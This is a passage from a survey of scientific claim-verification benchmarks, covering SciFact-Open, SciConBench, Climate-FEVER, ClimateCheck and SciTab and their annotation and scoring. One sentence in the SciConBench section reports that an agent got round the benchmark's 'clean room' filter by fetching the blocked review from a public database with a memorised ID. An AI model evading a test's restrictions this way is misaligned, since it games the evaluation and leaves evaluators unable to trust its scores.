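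The evidence is also very unevenly spread across claims. Half of it concerns 34 well-studied claims, such as "Obesity is determined in part by genetic factors", which gained 19 abstracts from the pool. Most claims gained none. Wadden and colleagues suggest that systems should rewrite a claim to fit each abstract, so that a user would learn under what conditions it holds. They published 91 such revisions as examples, but the benchmark's score doesn't measure how well a system writes them.

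### Answering without reading

SciFact-Open's scoring requires a system to point to particular abstracts. This makes it harder for the system to rely on memory than in a test that asks only whether a claim is true.

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OPENSCHOLAR*, adapted SciFact so that models had to find the evidence themselves. OpenScholar is a system that answers scientific questions from a store of 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages. The tests used an earlier version of the store, ending in January 2023. Asai and colleagues took 208 SciFact items labelled as supported or refuted, removed the abstracts, and asked models to search the store and answer "true" or "false". In principle, the task tests both retrieval and verdicts. They also ran the models closed-book, without access to the store.

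| Accuracy (%) | Closed-book | With retrieved passages | Full OpenScholar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.9 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |

In the full system, the model drafts an answer, criticises it, searches again if something is missing and revises. The 8B version also had special training. The full system raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.5 points, or about seven claims. About two thirds of SciFact's development claims with evidence are supported, so answering "true" every time would score about 66%. Without retrieval, the smallest model scored barely higher than that, and it gained a lot from retrieval. The larger models evidently knew many of the answers or guessed them from the wording.

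Retrieval improved the citations much more than the accuracy, which was nearly the same without it. GPT-4o's citation score was 0 out of 100 when it had to name supporting papers from memory, and 56.5 with the full system. Without retrieval, a reader could not have used the citations to check the answers.

MSVEC2 separates knowledge from reading more cleanly because it tests both on the same claims. In *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues collected 138 claims from fact-checking websites and science news. The first task is to say from prior knowledge whether a claim is true. The second is to read a paper's abstract and decide whether it supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it open. Neither task involves searching for evidence.

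Twenty-three college students did both tasks without looking anything up. On the first, the students got 71% right and the five language models got between 81% and 90%, with GPT-4o scoring highest. The fact-checkers' verdicts are on the public web, so they may well have been in the models' training data.

Knowing whether a claim is true helps little on the second task, because 60 of the 138 abstracts don't settle the question. GPT-4o's F1 scores for the three verdicts averaged 0.65, just above the students' 0.62, and it got only 66% of the verdicts right. So most of its 19-point lead on the first task seems to have come from knowing more rather than reading better.

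But that result depends on the instructions. GPT-4o got 80% right when given a single set of worked examples showing how to reason from abstract to verdict. The students saw a five-minute video with sample questions, which is hardly equivalent to those examples. GPT-4, an older model, averaged 0.76 without any examples, so Curtis and colleagues' results don't show a fixed limit on how well models read abstracts.

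### Winding the clock back

Another way to limit recall is to hide everything published after a certain date. *MATTER-OF-FACT* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) does this with 8,400 claims about superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. A language model generated a true claim and a matching false one from each result in recent papers. A system has to judge whether the claimed result is plausible. Each claim's cutoff date is the day its source paper first appeared, so if the paper came out in March 2024, the system may search only papers from February 2024 or earlier.

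No permitted document reports the result, so a model can do little direct matching of claims to evidence and must forecast the verdict instead. The benchmark tests verdicts based on indirect evidence, and retrieval is optional. Half the claims are true, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The scores of one model, o4-mini, show how much depends on what it may read:

| What o4-mini had to work with | Accuracy |
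|---|---|
| The claim and 20 solved examples | 71% |
| The same, plus papers from before the cutoff | 71% |
| The same, plus papers from any date | 90% |
| The claim and its source paper | 96% |

Earlier papers did not improve accuracy. It rose only when the search could return the source paper itself, or papers citing it, and the model could compare the claim with a reported result. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 72%, 71%, 87% and, on a subset of the claims, 100%. Most of the benchmarks covered so far measure only whether a model can read a paper that contains the answer, which is a very different ability from judging a claim before that paper exists.

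The cutoff restricts the search, but not what a model learned in training. Jansen and colleagues therefore compared each model's accuracy on papers from before and after its training data ended. The differences were about one percentage point (Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, scored 67% on the older papers and 66% on the newer ones), so the models were probably not remembering the source papers.

Clues in the wording are harder to rule out. The 20 solved examples raised o4-mini's accuracy from 58% to 71%, a large gain given that most of the examples were about other materials. They may have taught it what sort of claim counts as infeasible, or what the generated false claims tend to look like. Jansen and colleagues had told the claim-writing model to avoid negations and other giveaways, but a fixed instruction does not reliably prevent them.

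### When the document does not settle the claim

Two studies from 2026 return to an easier search problem by giving the system the right paper. They are still useful because both test whether a model can detect that a text doesn't answer the question, which is where the systems tested on SciFact-Open failed.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, from November, gives the system the document, so it mainly tests whether the system reaches the right verdict. It uses the 448 SciFact claims and 1,587 claims from CliniFact, a dataset about clinical research. Qwen3 8B did best on the combined set, with a macro-F1 of 0.79. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.72 and Mistral 7B 0.64.

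The small entailment model, which judges one sentence at a time, did about as well as the language models on SciFact. On CliniFact, it labeled 27% of all claims correctly, while the language models labeled 79% to 84% correctly. The CliniFact documents neither support nor refute about two thirds of the claims, and the entailment model gave the correct answer, "not enough information", for only 47 of these 1,025 claims.

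In one such case, the model rated the five sentences selected from the document as 97% neutral towards the claim. The rule for combining its ratings ignores neutrality and compares only the remaining support and contradiction. Support made up 55% of that remainder, just over the 52% threshold, so the verdict was "supported". The rule works well when at least one sentence gives evidence for or against the claim, but its verdict is meaningless when none does.

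The researchers also tried accepting a verdict of supported or refuted only if the entailment model and the language model agreed, and otherwise answering "not enough information". This rule made every language model perform worse. For Qwen3, it corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones.

The combined benchmark has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. Every refuted claim comes from SciFact and every "not enough information" claim comes from CliniFact. The results therefore cannot separate a model's skill at recognising contradictions from its skill with SciFact's kind of text.

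The second study deals with abstracts too short to settle a claim. In *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it. GPT-5.4 first labels the claim using the abstract. If the label is "supported" or "refuted", the process ends. If it is "not enough information", the system fetches the full paper, selects the two long passages most similar to the claim, and passes them to GPT-4 for a verdict. About a third of cases reach this second stage. The system only has to fetch a paper that the citation already identifies, so this study too tests verdicts.

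Sadeghi and colleagues evaluated it on SCITANCE, a variant of SciFact that keeps the original citing sentences instead of rewriting them as short claims. The system reached a micro-F1 (here equal to accuracy) of 86.7, compared with 82.2 for GPT-4 reading only abstracts. The test set has 91 items, so the difference is about four items.

It is also doubtful that the four came from better evidence. SCITANCE derives from SciFact, where annotators read only abstracts. If the body of a paper supports a claim that the abstract leaves open, a system that finds the passage and correctly answers "supported" is scored as wrong. Some of the gain may come from a second opinion. On the other SCITANCE items, GPT-5.4 had answered "not enough information" for 33% of the supported claims, and GPT-4 gave that answer less often.

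Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 93.2% right when it only had to choose between supported and refuted. It got 81.1% right when it could also answer "not enough information" and the test included claims that called for that answer. On the items outside the test set, it marked 34% of the claims without enough evidence as supported.

### Writing the conclusion

A person with a medical question usually wants to know what all the studies together show. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciConBench, which tests whether AI agents can find and synthesize that evidence. The questions come from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and write a conclusion. An agent gets the question, searches the web and writes its own conclusion.

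A language model then splits both conclusions into single facts. Precision depends on how many of the agent's facts the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. Suppose an agent states ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{6}{10} \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{10}\right) = 0.54$$

Recall is the share of the experts' facts that appear in the agent's conclusion. If the conclusion includes four of ten facts, recall is 0.4 and the factual F1 is 0.46. The experts' own conclusion scores about 0.95 when submitted.

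Agents could simply find the Cochrane review and copy it, so Jung and colleagues route the agents' searches through a filter they call a clean room. It blocks the review, other pages that mention Cochrane in certain places, and search results published after the review. To limit how much the models can answer from memory, the main test uses only the 268 reviews that were published after the newest model's training data ended.

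All eight systems had a lower factual F1 with the filter, by between 0.02 and 0.17. The best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, fell from 0.508 to 0.337. The filter also removes some legitimate evidence, but Jung and colleagues found that this was rare in a sample of 150 search results and pages. In one later run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the filter by requesting the review from a public database, using an identification number it had memorised.

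Newer models do better. In the October 2026 version of the paper, GPT-6.1 Sol reaches 0.411 in the clean room. Each month, Princeton University's live dashboard, *SciConBench*, adds newly published reviews and tests the latest model from each of seven leading laboratories on both these and a fixed set. The new reviews keep the test more recent than the models' training data, and the fixed set makes scores from different months comparable.

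The agents had more trouble synthesizing studies than finding them. Jung and colleagues read 20 records of agents at work and found synthesis errors in 18 and retrieval or source-selection errors in six. For example, the agents stated very uncertain findings with confidence or gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Even OpenEvidence, a commercial service for doctors that could freely consult the Cochrane reviews, contradicted the review at least once in 51% of its answers.

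The scoring relies on claim verification, in which a small language model compares each of the agent's facts with the review and gives one of three verdicts, much as in SciFact. Its verdicts matched those of individual medical experts about 70% of the time, and the two experts matched each other 69% of the time. The experts' kappa was 0.52, compared with 0.75 for SciFact's annotators. An agent also loses precision for a true fact that the review does not mention, so errors are not the only cause of a low score.

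## Climate-FEVER: claims from the internet checked against Wikipedia

*CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) uses claims about climate change that people published online, including people who reject the science, whereas SciFact's claims come from scientists' own papers. CLIMATE-FEVER keeps FEVER's format, with Wikipedia as the source of evidence, but replaces FEVER's artificial claims with 1,535 real ones.

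The claims found online look very different from those in FEVER. One of the few FEVER claims about the climate reads "The Gray wolf is threatened by global warming." One that Diggelmann and colleagues found online accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, of misleading humanity about the climate and sea levels. The same sentence also predicts a new cooling period driven by the sun.

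### Collecting the claims

Diggelmann and colleagues searched Google for climate keywords and gathered more than 3,000 claims, half from scientifically informed sources and half from sceptics or deniers. Climate scientists then cast up to five votes on whether each claim was verifiable, and about half of the claims passed.

A verifiable claim must be a single English sentence that is consistent, unambiguous and understandable without much background. It may make several assertions at once, which SciFact's rules would forbid. It must also be possible to find evidence that makes a reader less uncertain about whether the claim is true. This requirement is much weaker than entailment, since a text can make a claim more likely without establishing it.

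One claim that Diggelmann and colleagues excluded as inconsistent was that unprecedented climate change has raised the sea level at Sydney Harbour by "approximately 0.0 cm". It was presumably sarcasm, which is common in online arguments and hard to fit into this format.

### Five sentences chosen by a machine

For each claim, a search system picked the evidence in three steps. It found ten Wikipedia articles about the people and things named in the claim, chose the 100 sentences closest to the claim in meaning, and ranked those to select the best five. The models used in the last two steps were trained on FEVER to recognise evidence. Annotators then labelled each of the five sentences separately, which gave 7,675 labelled claim-sentence pairs.

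FEVER's annotators picked out the evidence themselves, but Climate-FEVER's could only judge the five sentences the system gave them for each claim. "Not enough information" therefore means that those five sentences don't settle the claim, though another sentence in Wikipedia might. The dataset doesn't separate claims that Wikipedia can't settle from claims for which the search missed the evidence.

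One claim says that a paper by professors Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels concludes that half of the warming from 1980 to 2002 came from the urban heat island effect, the tendency of cities to be warmer than their surroundings. Four of the five sentences the system retrieved are about the men's careers and other work, probably because the claim gives their names and universities. The fifth describes the paper and reports almost exactly that conclusion, so the verdict is "supported".

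That verdict is right, because the claim is about what the paper concluded, and the paper did conclude this. But a reader could easily take "supported" to mean that cities really caused half of the warming.

The evidence is also less varied than the number of pairs suggests. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, re-tested models on 29 climate datasets and looked for duplicates in each. They counted 3,473 duplicates among Climate-FEVER's 7,675 evidence entries, because the search often returned the same sentence for several claims.

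### From votes to a verdict

The verdict on each sentence is the majority vote of its annotators, and a tie counts as "not enough information". A fixed rule then combines the five verdicts into one for the whole claim, with "disputed" as a fourth possibility:

| Verdicts on the five sentences | Verdict on the claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported, none refuted | Supported | 655 |
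| At least one refuted, none supported | Refuted | 253 |
| At least one of each | Disputed | 153 |
| All "not enough information" | Not enough information | 474 |

The claim about McKitrick and Michaels is labelled "supported" because one sentence supports it and the other four are uninformative. If one of those four had refuted it, the label would be "disputed". The label would also be "disputed" with four sentences against the claim and one in favour, because the rule takes no account of how many sentences are on each side or how good they are.

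A single annotator can therefore change the verdict on a claim. Suppose a claim has only one supporting sentence, and two people judge it. If one of them decides that it isn't quite enough, the vote is tied, and both the sentence and the claim become "not enough information".

Such ties were common. Diggelmann and colleagues aimed for five votes on each pair but got 2.4 on average. They divided the pairs into ten batches, and in six of these each pair had exactly two voters, so any disagreement produced the label "not enough information". Their reported agreement rates imply that this happened to about 2,000 of the roughly 4,600 pairs in those six batches, or 44%. The label therefore often reflects a disagreement between two people rather than a shared judgement that the sentence is uninformative.

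Annotator agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.334 over the whole dataset and between 0.09 and 0.52 in individual batches. Agreement was much higher for FEVER and SciFact. Diggelmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the task is hard even for people, but it may also reflect unclear instructions. Calamai and colleagues could not tell from the guidelines whether a "supporting" sentence must entail the claim or only be in line with it. Two annotators labelling for the second time reached 0.43, so practice or a shared understanding of the labels probably helped.

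### When close enough counts as support

In the published examples, annotators often chose the looser reading. One claim is that Greenland's melting ice sheet is already a major contributor to rising seas, and that losing all of it would raise the oceans by six metres and flood many of the world's largest cities. All five Wikipedia sentences give the rise as about seven metres. The annotators marked all five as supporting the claim, and Diggelmann and colleagues defend this, arguing that the general claim still holds.

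That seems reasonable for the number, since the true figure makes the warning stronger. But none of the five sentences mentions cities or how much Greenland contributes today, so the verdict on the whole claim depends on evidence for only one part of it.

Another claim is that human actions caused more than 100 per cent of the past century's warming. This is possible if natural factors alone would have cooled the planet, because people would then have caused more warming than thermometers show. The annotators accepted as support several sentences saying that humans caused *most* of the recent warming, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't entail it. But they marked a very similar sentence, which attributes most of the warming over 140 years to greenhouse gases from human activity, as "not enough information".

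Some refutations are equally loose. The claim "Beginning in 2005, however, polar ice modestly receded for several years" was labelled "refuted" because of one sentence, which seems to be the title of a web page: "Continued Sea Ice Decline in 2005". A decline in 2005 fits the claim fairly well. Perhaps the annotator took "continued" to mean the retreat had begun earlier, or thought "modestly" was wrong, but the sentence doesn't give the size of the decline.

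Annotators working to FEVER's stricter rules would probably have answered "not enough information" in most of these cases.

### Disputed claims

One disputed claim is that an article in the journal *Science* showed carbon dioxide rising 200 to 1,000 years after temperatures did. Sceptics often use this lag to argue that carbon dioxide doesn't cause warming. According to the supporting sentence, which is about Antarctic ice cores, carbon dioxide either rose together with the temperature at the end of past ice ages or lagged it by less than 1,000 years. The refuting sentence says that carbon dioxide follows recent warming by only five months.

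Both sentences can be true because they describe different periods. Many of the conflicts in SciFact-Open also came from studies that covered different cases. Neither sentence mentions the article in *Science*, so neither shows whether the claim reports it correctly. The claim also doesn't address whether a lag in the distant past tells us anything about the cause of warming today, which is the question that matters most to the public argument.

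Other disputed claims have hardly any evidence on one side. "Droughts and floods have not changed since we've been using fossil fuels" has one supporting sentence, about research that found little change in drought over 60 years. One of the sentences marked as refuting the claim says only that floods and droughts may have changed but that such changes are hard to identify, which a careful reader would not count as a refutation.

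Neither FEVER nor SciFact has such claims, so these 153 are among Climate-FEVER's most distinctive features. Unfortunately, Diggelmann and colleagues left them out of their own test to keep it compatible with FEVER's scoring.

They also had reservations about giving claims a final verdict at all. They called the method of combining votes too naive, because the retrieved sentences often cover only some aspects of a claim. They thought evidence could at best refute a claim and never finally establish it. They assigned verdicts to whole claims only to measure how well a FEVER system would do, and also published the verdicts on individual sentences.

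### A FEVER system on real claims

Diggelmann and colleagues tested a system trained on FEVER to give one verdict based on five retrieved sentences together. Its accuracy was 77.7% on FEVER and 38.8% on Climate-FEVER. They describe the Climate-FEVER result as only slightly better than chance. Always answering "supported" would score 47%, because 655 of the 1,382 undisputed claims are supported.

The errors were far from random:

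| Recorded verdict | Claims | Correct | Labelled "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 655 | 10.5% | 80.3% |
| Refuted | 253 | 43.9% | 53.0% |
| Not enough information | 474 | 75.1% | 75.1% |

The model missed nearly all of the supported claims, mostly because it judged the evidence insufficient. When it answered "supported", it was right 78% of the time. Its macro-F1 was about 0.36, well above the 0.21 for always answering "supported", so it had some ability to distinguish the verdicts.

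Diggelmann and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the difference between real claims and FEVER's artificial ones. Real claims are certainly longer and messier, but a difference in labelling standards probably explains a good part of the drop too. A model trained on FEVER's strict labels would tend to reject a sentence that says seven metres as evidence for a claim that says six. The model read the same five sentences that the recorded verdicts depend on, which is effectively the given-evidence setting, so poor search can't explain the drop.

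### Language models and an unclear standard

Calamai and colleagues later ran newer models on the individual pairs. They gave the language models instructions without training them on the dataset, and trained two smaller models on it for comparison. They calculated a human score from the annotators' votes.

| | Macro-F1 on pairs |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.28 |
| Simple model using word frequencies | 0.46 |
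| Best small model trained on the dataset | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 |
| Human annotators | 0.68 |

The 95% confidence interval for the human score is about 0.55 to 0.81, so Llama 3.1 70B may already predict the labels as well as a typical annotator. For verdicts on whole claims, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.50 and the human annotators 0.60.

Calamai and colleagues read 20 of GPT-4o-mini's errors. In ten, the model had answered "not enough information" where the label was "supported". In the other ten, it had answered "refuted" where the label was "not enough information". All 20 involved the ambiguity about what "supporting" means. The exact count matters less than the pattern, because the researchers could see both the label and the model's answer while judging, and two of them agreed only weakly when sorting errors across the datasets (a kappa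 of 0.395).

Removing the pairs on which annotators disagreed doesn't solve the problem. The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes the individual votes. *Listen to the Context* (2025) tested an automatic claim checker on only the 3,348 undisputed pairs with unanimous labels, and merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported". The checker got 67.1% right, even with only two possible answers. The researchers observed that it was strict and required the evidence to state the claim explicitly. Evidently, annotators can agree with one another and still apply a looser standard than a model does.

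Specialised climate knowledge seems to help little. *Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on all 7,675 pairs, and the best scores were around 0.6. ClimateGPT 13B, a model adapted to climate text, scored 0.25 without examples and 0.45 with five solved examples. The examples may have shown it how these annotators use the labels, but they could equally have helped it answer in the right format.

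It is unclear whether training on the dataset helps. In Calamai and colleagues' tests, the trained models did worse than the larger language models, but *SciClaims* reports that two trained models beat its untrained system. The two studies split the data differently, which can greatly affect the results. Calamai and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had split Climate-FEVER by claim-sentence pair, so the same claim appeared in both the training and test data, paired with different sentences.

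All these models are small or old for late 2026. A stronger model might do better, but it would have to guess which standard the annotators applied to each pair. Gains well beyond the human score would be hard to interpret as better judgement about the climate.

### Research in place of Wikipedia

A model can also do well on Climate-FEVER without reading a study, because the evidence consists of single Wikipedia sentences written for the general public. Later work checks claims against the studies themselves.

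*Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025) describes Climinator, a system that relies on IPCC reports and research papers. Markus Leippold was also one of Climate-FEVER's creators. Several language models act as "advocates", each informed by different sources, and a "mediator" model questions them and combines their answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (2024), reports high accuracy on claims from the fact-checking websites Climate Feedback and Skeptical Science.

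The researchers also added an advocate that argued for climate denial, and the debate still reliably reached the scientific consensus. This result is reassuring for a public fact-checking tool, but it is a weaker test of judgement because the underlying models had probably learned the consensus on well-known claims in training.

ClimateCheck is closer to a re-annotation of Climate-FEVER. *The ClimateCheck Dataset* (Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm, 2025) matches 1,325 climate claims, 741 of them from Climate-FEVER, with abstracts from a collection of about 394,000 publications. A language model rewrote the more formal claims to sound like social media posts. For example, a statement that Arctic sea ice has become smaller and thinner turned into a post that begins "The Arctic sea ice is in trouble!", calls for action and ends with hashtags.

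The first version has 435 of these claims and 3,048 claim-abstract pairs. Two graduate students in climate science labelled each pair, and a third person settled disagreements. Each pair has its own verdict, and these are not combined into one verdict per claim. Agreement was much higher than in Climate-FEVER, with a kappa of 0.69. Part of the difference probably comes from how the pairs were selected, since annotators at first saw only abstracts that at least three of six models had judged to contain evidence. The researchers also split or shortened claims that made several assertions. Still, the higher agreement suggests that using claims from the internet did not make Climate-FEVER's low agreement inevitable.

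*ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used an enlarged version. Systems had to find five abstracts for each claim and give a verdict on each. The best system used an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, without further training. It found 44% of the relevant abstracts and reached an F1 of 0.74 for its verdicts. This F1 gives common verdicts more weight, so it isn't comparable with the macro-F1 scores above.

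The most common error here was the opposite of the FEVER system's. The best system labelled 27% of the "not enough information" pairs as supported. Another team's best model, GPT-4o-mini, did so for 48% and also labelled 39% of the refuted pairs as supported. On Climate-FEVER, GPT-4o-mini had often been stricter than the annotators, so the same model can look too cautious on one benchmark and too credulous on another. This is not a controlled comparison, because the prompts and the length of the evidence differed.

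Refuted pairs were the hardest, and no system in the competition recognised more than 68% of them. The researchers also sorted the claims into recurring lines of argument and examined how two systems did on each. Both systems found relevant abstracts about equally well for every kind of claim, but they were best at refuting claims that the effects of climate change aren't bad, and worst with claims that climate policies won't work or that climate science can't be trusted.

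Abu Ahmad and colleagues think that better models alone won't fix this. Claims about policy often depend on values or economics, which a climate study may not address. Someone who claims that climate scientists are unreliable is also rejecting the abstracts those scientists write as evidence. The researchers suggest identifying such claims first, then looking for other kinds of evidence or passing the claims to a person.

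## SciTab: claims checked against tables

Many scientific findings are reported as numbers in a table, and the surrounding text only comments on them. SciTab tests whether a model can check such comments against the table. The model receives one table from a computer science paper, its caption and a claim, and must give one of the three verdicts. The table is always the right one for the claim, so SciTab belongs to the given-evidence setting.

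Lu and colleagues published SciTab in December 2023 because they found earlier benchmarks too simple. People had written the claims specifically for those benchmarks, and a single sentence was usually enough to check each one. SEM-TAB-FACTS, an older dataset of scientific tables, has more than four times as many claims as SciTab, but crowd workers wrote them, and by Lu and colleagues' count none requires more than one step of reasoning.

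### Where the claims come from

Lu and colleagues started from SciGen, a collection of tables from computer science papers with the passages that describe them. A graduate student reviewed 1,301 descriptions and selected 872 that highlight or interpret the data, for example by pointing out the highest value. Sentences that only direct readers to a table did not count as claims.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, then wrote the other two kinds of claim. For each real claim, it was instructed to write a counter-claim that reversed the meaning "with minimum edits". It also generated five claims related to each table, in the hope that many of them could be neither confirmed nor refuted from the table.

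One false claim in the benchmark's prompts is that a model called CMOW-C scores five points higher than CMOW-R on two language tests. In the table, CMOW-R scores higher on both, by 4.8 and 6.1 points. The original sentence presumably had the names in the opposite order, and the false version sounds natural.

Twelve computer science students checked the claims, with two students assigned to each. They kept a real claim only if the table alone supported it, and a counter-claim only if the table refuted it. Two of the researchers resolved the remaining problems. Agreement (kappa) was 0.63 for the counter-claims and 0.72 for the unverifiable claims, both a little below SciFact's 0.75.

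| Candidates | Number | Kept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from papers | 872 | 457 | Supported |
| Counter-claims by InstructGPT | 872 | 411 | Refuted |
| New claims by InstructGPT | 900 | 356 | Not enough information |

(The kept claims add up to 1,224, one short of the published total of 1,225.)

The students rejected about 60% of the claims InstructGPT had made up, often because they were illogical or had little to do with the table. They also found ten real claims that the accompanying tables did not support, sometimes because a number was wrong.

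The way SciTab was built links each verdict to a type of author. Every supported claim is a sentence a researcher wrote in a published paper, and every "not enough information" claim was written by a language model. A model being tested could use the difference in style to guess the verdict. It might also recognise a published sentence from its training data, which it could not do with an edited one.

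Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not Routed*, tested whether a claim's wording gives away its label, using 162 of the supported and refuted claims. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three open models as the models read each claim without its table. Given one supported and one refuted claim, the best classifier for each model ranked the supported one higher 58% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the layer of each model that did best on the test claims themselves. The wording is therefore at most a weak clue to whether a claim is supported or refuted. The test didn't include the claims that InstructGPT wrote from scratch, where a difference in style is most likely.

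### Counting the steps

In the example that Lu and colleagues work through, the claim concerns how far the "productivity" of an item called A exceeds random chance. Checking it takes four steps:

1. The caption explains that the column headed "Prod." contains productivity.
2. The cell where that column meets the last row, which belongs to A, contains 57.5%.
3. Random chance is 50%.
4. The difference is 57.5 − 50 = 7.5 percentage points.

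Direct evidence matching is not enough here, because the reader has to supply the 50% chance level and calculate the difference. Lu and colleagues classify the third step as common sense, but that is true only for a reader who knows the task has two equally likely outcomes. With four equally likely outcomes, chance would be 25%.

They broke down 100 claims in this way and counted 476 steps, or 4.76 per claim. The longest chain had 11 steps, and 86% of the claims needed at least three. Their 14 types of step fall into four groups:

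| What the reader has to do | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| Compare values (which is larger, highest, rising and so on) | 39.0% |
| Find a cell, row or column | 23.7% |
| Supply knowledge from the caption, the field or common sense | 22.7% |
| Add, subtract or divide | 14.6% |

Looking up single cells and comparing two numbers make up 40% of all steps by themselves.

A claim can take many steps to check and still be easy. Another claim is "RoBERTa-large outperforms BERT-large when fine-tuned on full and balanced COPA." To check it, the reader has to find four scores and make two comparisons, 87.7 against 76.5 and 89.0 against 74.5. That is six steps, but each comparison is trivial and neither depends on the other. The productivity claim takes fewer steps but arguably requires more thought.

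Long chains give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete five steps without error 77% of the time and eleven steps 57%. SciTab is clearly harder than a benchmark where one sentence is usually enough to check a claim, but part of the added difficulty is staying accurate over many easy steps.

None of SciTab's 14 types of reasoning step involves judging whether the numbers justify the conclusion. One claim is that a 1.95-point drop in accuracy, after the researchers removed part of their system, proves that their design is effective. In the table, accuracy falls from 88.64% to 86.69%, so the subtraction is correct and the claim is labeled "supported". A reviewer would want to know how much accuracy varies between training runs before accepting that the drop proves the design is effective.

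### When a false claim depends on one word

Lu and colleagues also examined the errors in 60 refuted claims. Of these claims, 42% contained a wrong calculation and 33% misused an approximate word such as "significantly" or "comparable". The rest were partly right, quoted a wrong value or made the wrong kind of comparison.

The SciTab paper presents this variety as a strength, because vague language and half-truths are common in real papers. That is a fair point, but the verdicts on such claims can be arbitrary. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is labeled false because 19.4 is "not significantly lower" than 23.3. It is 17% lower, which many people would call significant. Others would reserve the word for a difference that passes a statistical test, and would answer "not enough information" if the table reports no test. All three verdicts are defensible, but a model gets credit only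 for answering that the claim is false.

### GPT-4 and one human annotator

The 2023 results are now mostly of historical interest. Scores are macro-F1, out of 100, for models given no worked examples. Lu and colleagues left the "not enough information" claims out of the version with two verdicts.

| | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 33 |
| Best open model | 63.6 | 38.1 |
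| InstructGPT | 68.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 64.8 |
| One human annotator | 92.4 | 84.7 |

Models built for tables did no better than general ones. The best table model, TAPEX, scored 56.1 when choosing between two verdicts. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on Wikipedia tables prepared it poorly for scientific ones, which usually have headings on the rows as well as the columns.

Both OpenAI models had trouble with the third verdict, "not enough information". InstructGPT often chose it when the table had enough information to judge the claim, while GPT-4 tended to give a definite verdict when the table had too little.

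The human scores come from one person, who judged 40 claims by choosing between two possible verdicts and 60 by choosing among three, and got about 37 and 51 right. Samples this small leave a wide margin of error, roughly 80% to 97% for the first score and 74% to 92% for the second. GPT-4 scored below both ranges, so this annotator was very probably better at the task.

The figures are much less useful as an upper limit for models. The annotator came from the same pool of students who had checked the dataset and had received the same training, which would have included the conventions for borderline claims. Someone with more expertise but without that training might score lower. One annotator's results also can't show how much people differ, or whether the roughly nine misses out of 60 were the annotator's mistakes or errors in the dataset. A model that scores 90 with three verdicts would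 have reproduced SciTab's labels better than this student did, but that wouldn't show that it checks tables better than people do.

### Reasoning aloud and writing programs

Lu and colleagues expected models to do better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) or wrote a short Python program to do the calculations.

Neither reasoning first nor using programs improved on answering directly. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 78.0 when it answered directly and 76.9 when it reasoned first, a difference too small to matter. Programs scored 63.8, compared with 68.1 for InstructGPT answering directly.

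Lu and colleagues examined 50 claims that the programs got wrong. In half of them, the program used numbers from the wrong cells or left out some of the cells it needed. Another 22% involved vague wording that the program could not express properly. One program translated "comparable" as "larger than". In 20%, the arithmetic went wrong, for example when Python produced 1.9499999, which did not equal 1.95. The remaining 8% were ordinary programming errors.

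Programs are good at arithmetic, but arithmetic makes up only about 15% of the steps in SciTab. They don't help a model find the right cell or decide what a vague word means. Written reasoning probably doesn't either, since reasoning that starts from the wrong number will usually end with the wrong verdict, however careful the later steps are.

Results for written reasoning have changed with newer models. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 429 SciTab claims with all three verdicts. It compared direct answers, written reasoning, and the use of two kinds of tool, database queries and Python programs.

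| Macro-F1, three verdicts | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Database queries | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 69.1 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 63.0 | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 49.6 | 66.4 | 60.1 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3 27B | 50.7 | 61.9 | 52.9 | 56.1 |

All four models scored highest with written reasoning. Using tools could work about as well when a program rewrote the instructions to improve the results. This raised Qwen3 32B's score with Python from 57.5 to 69.3, while GPT-4o's best score with any method was 70.5.

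When reasoning in writing, the models sometimes read a lower number as a worse result, even for measures such as error rates, where lower is better. In a sample of 50 claims, Qwen3 32B got six right with database queries that it got wrong with written reasoning. In four of the six written answers, the model made this mistake after finding the right numbers and comparing them correctly.

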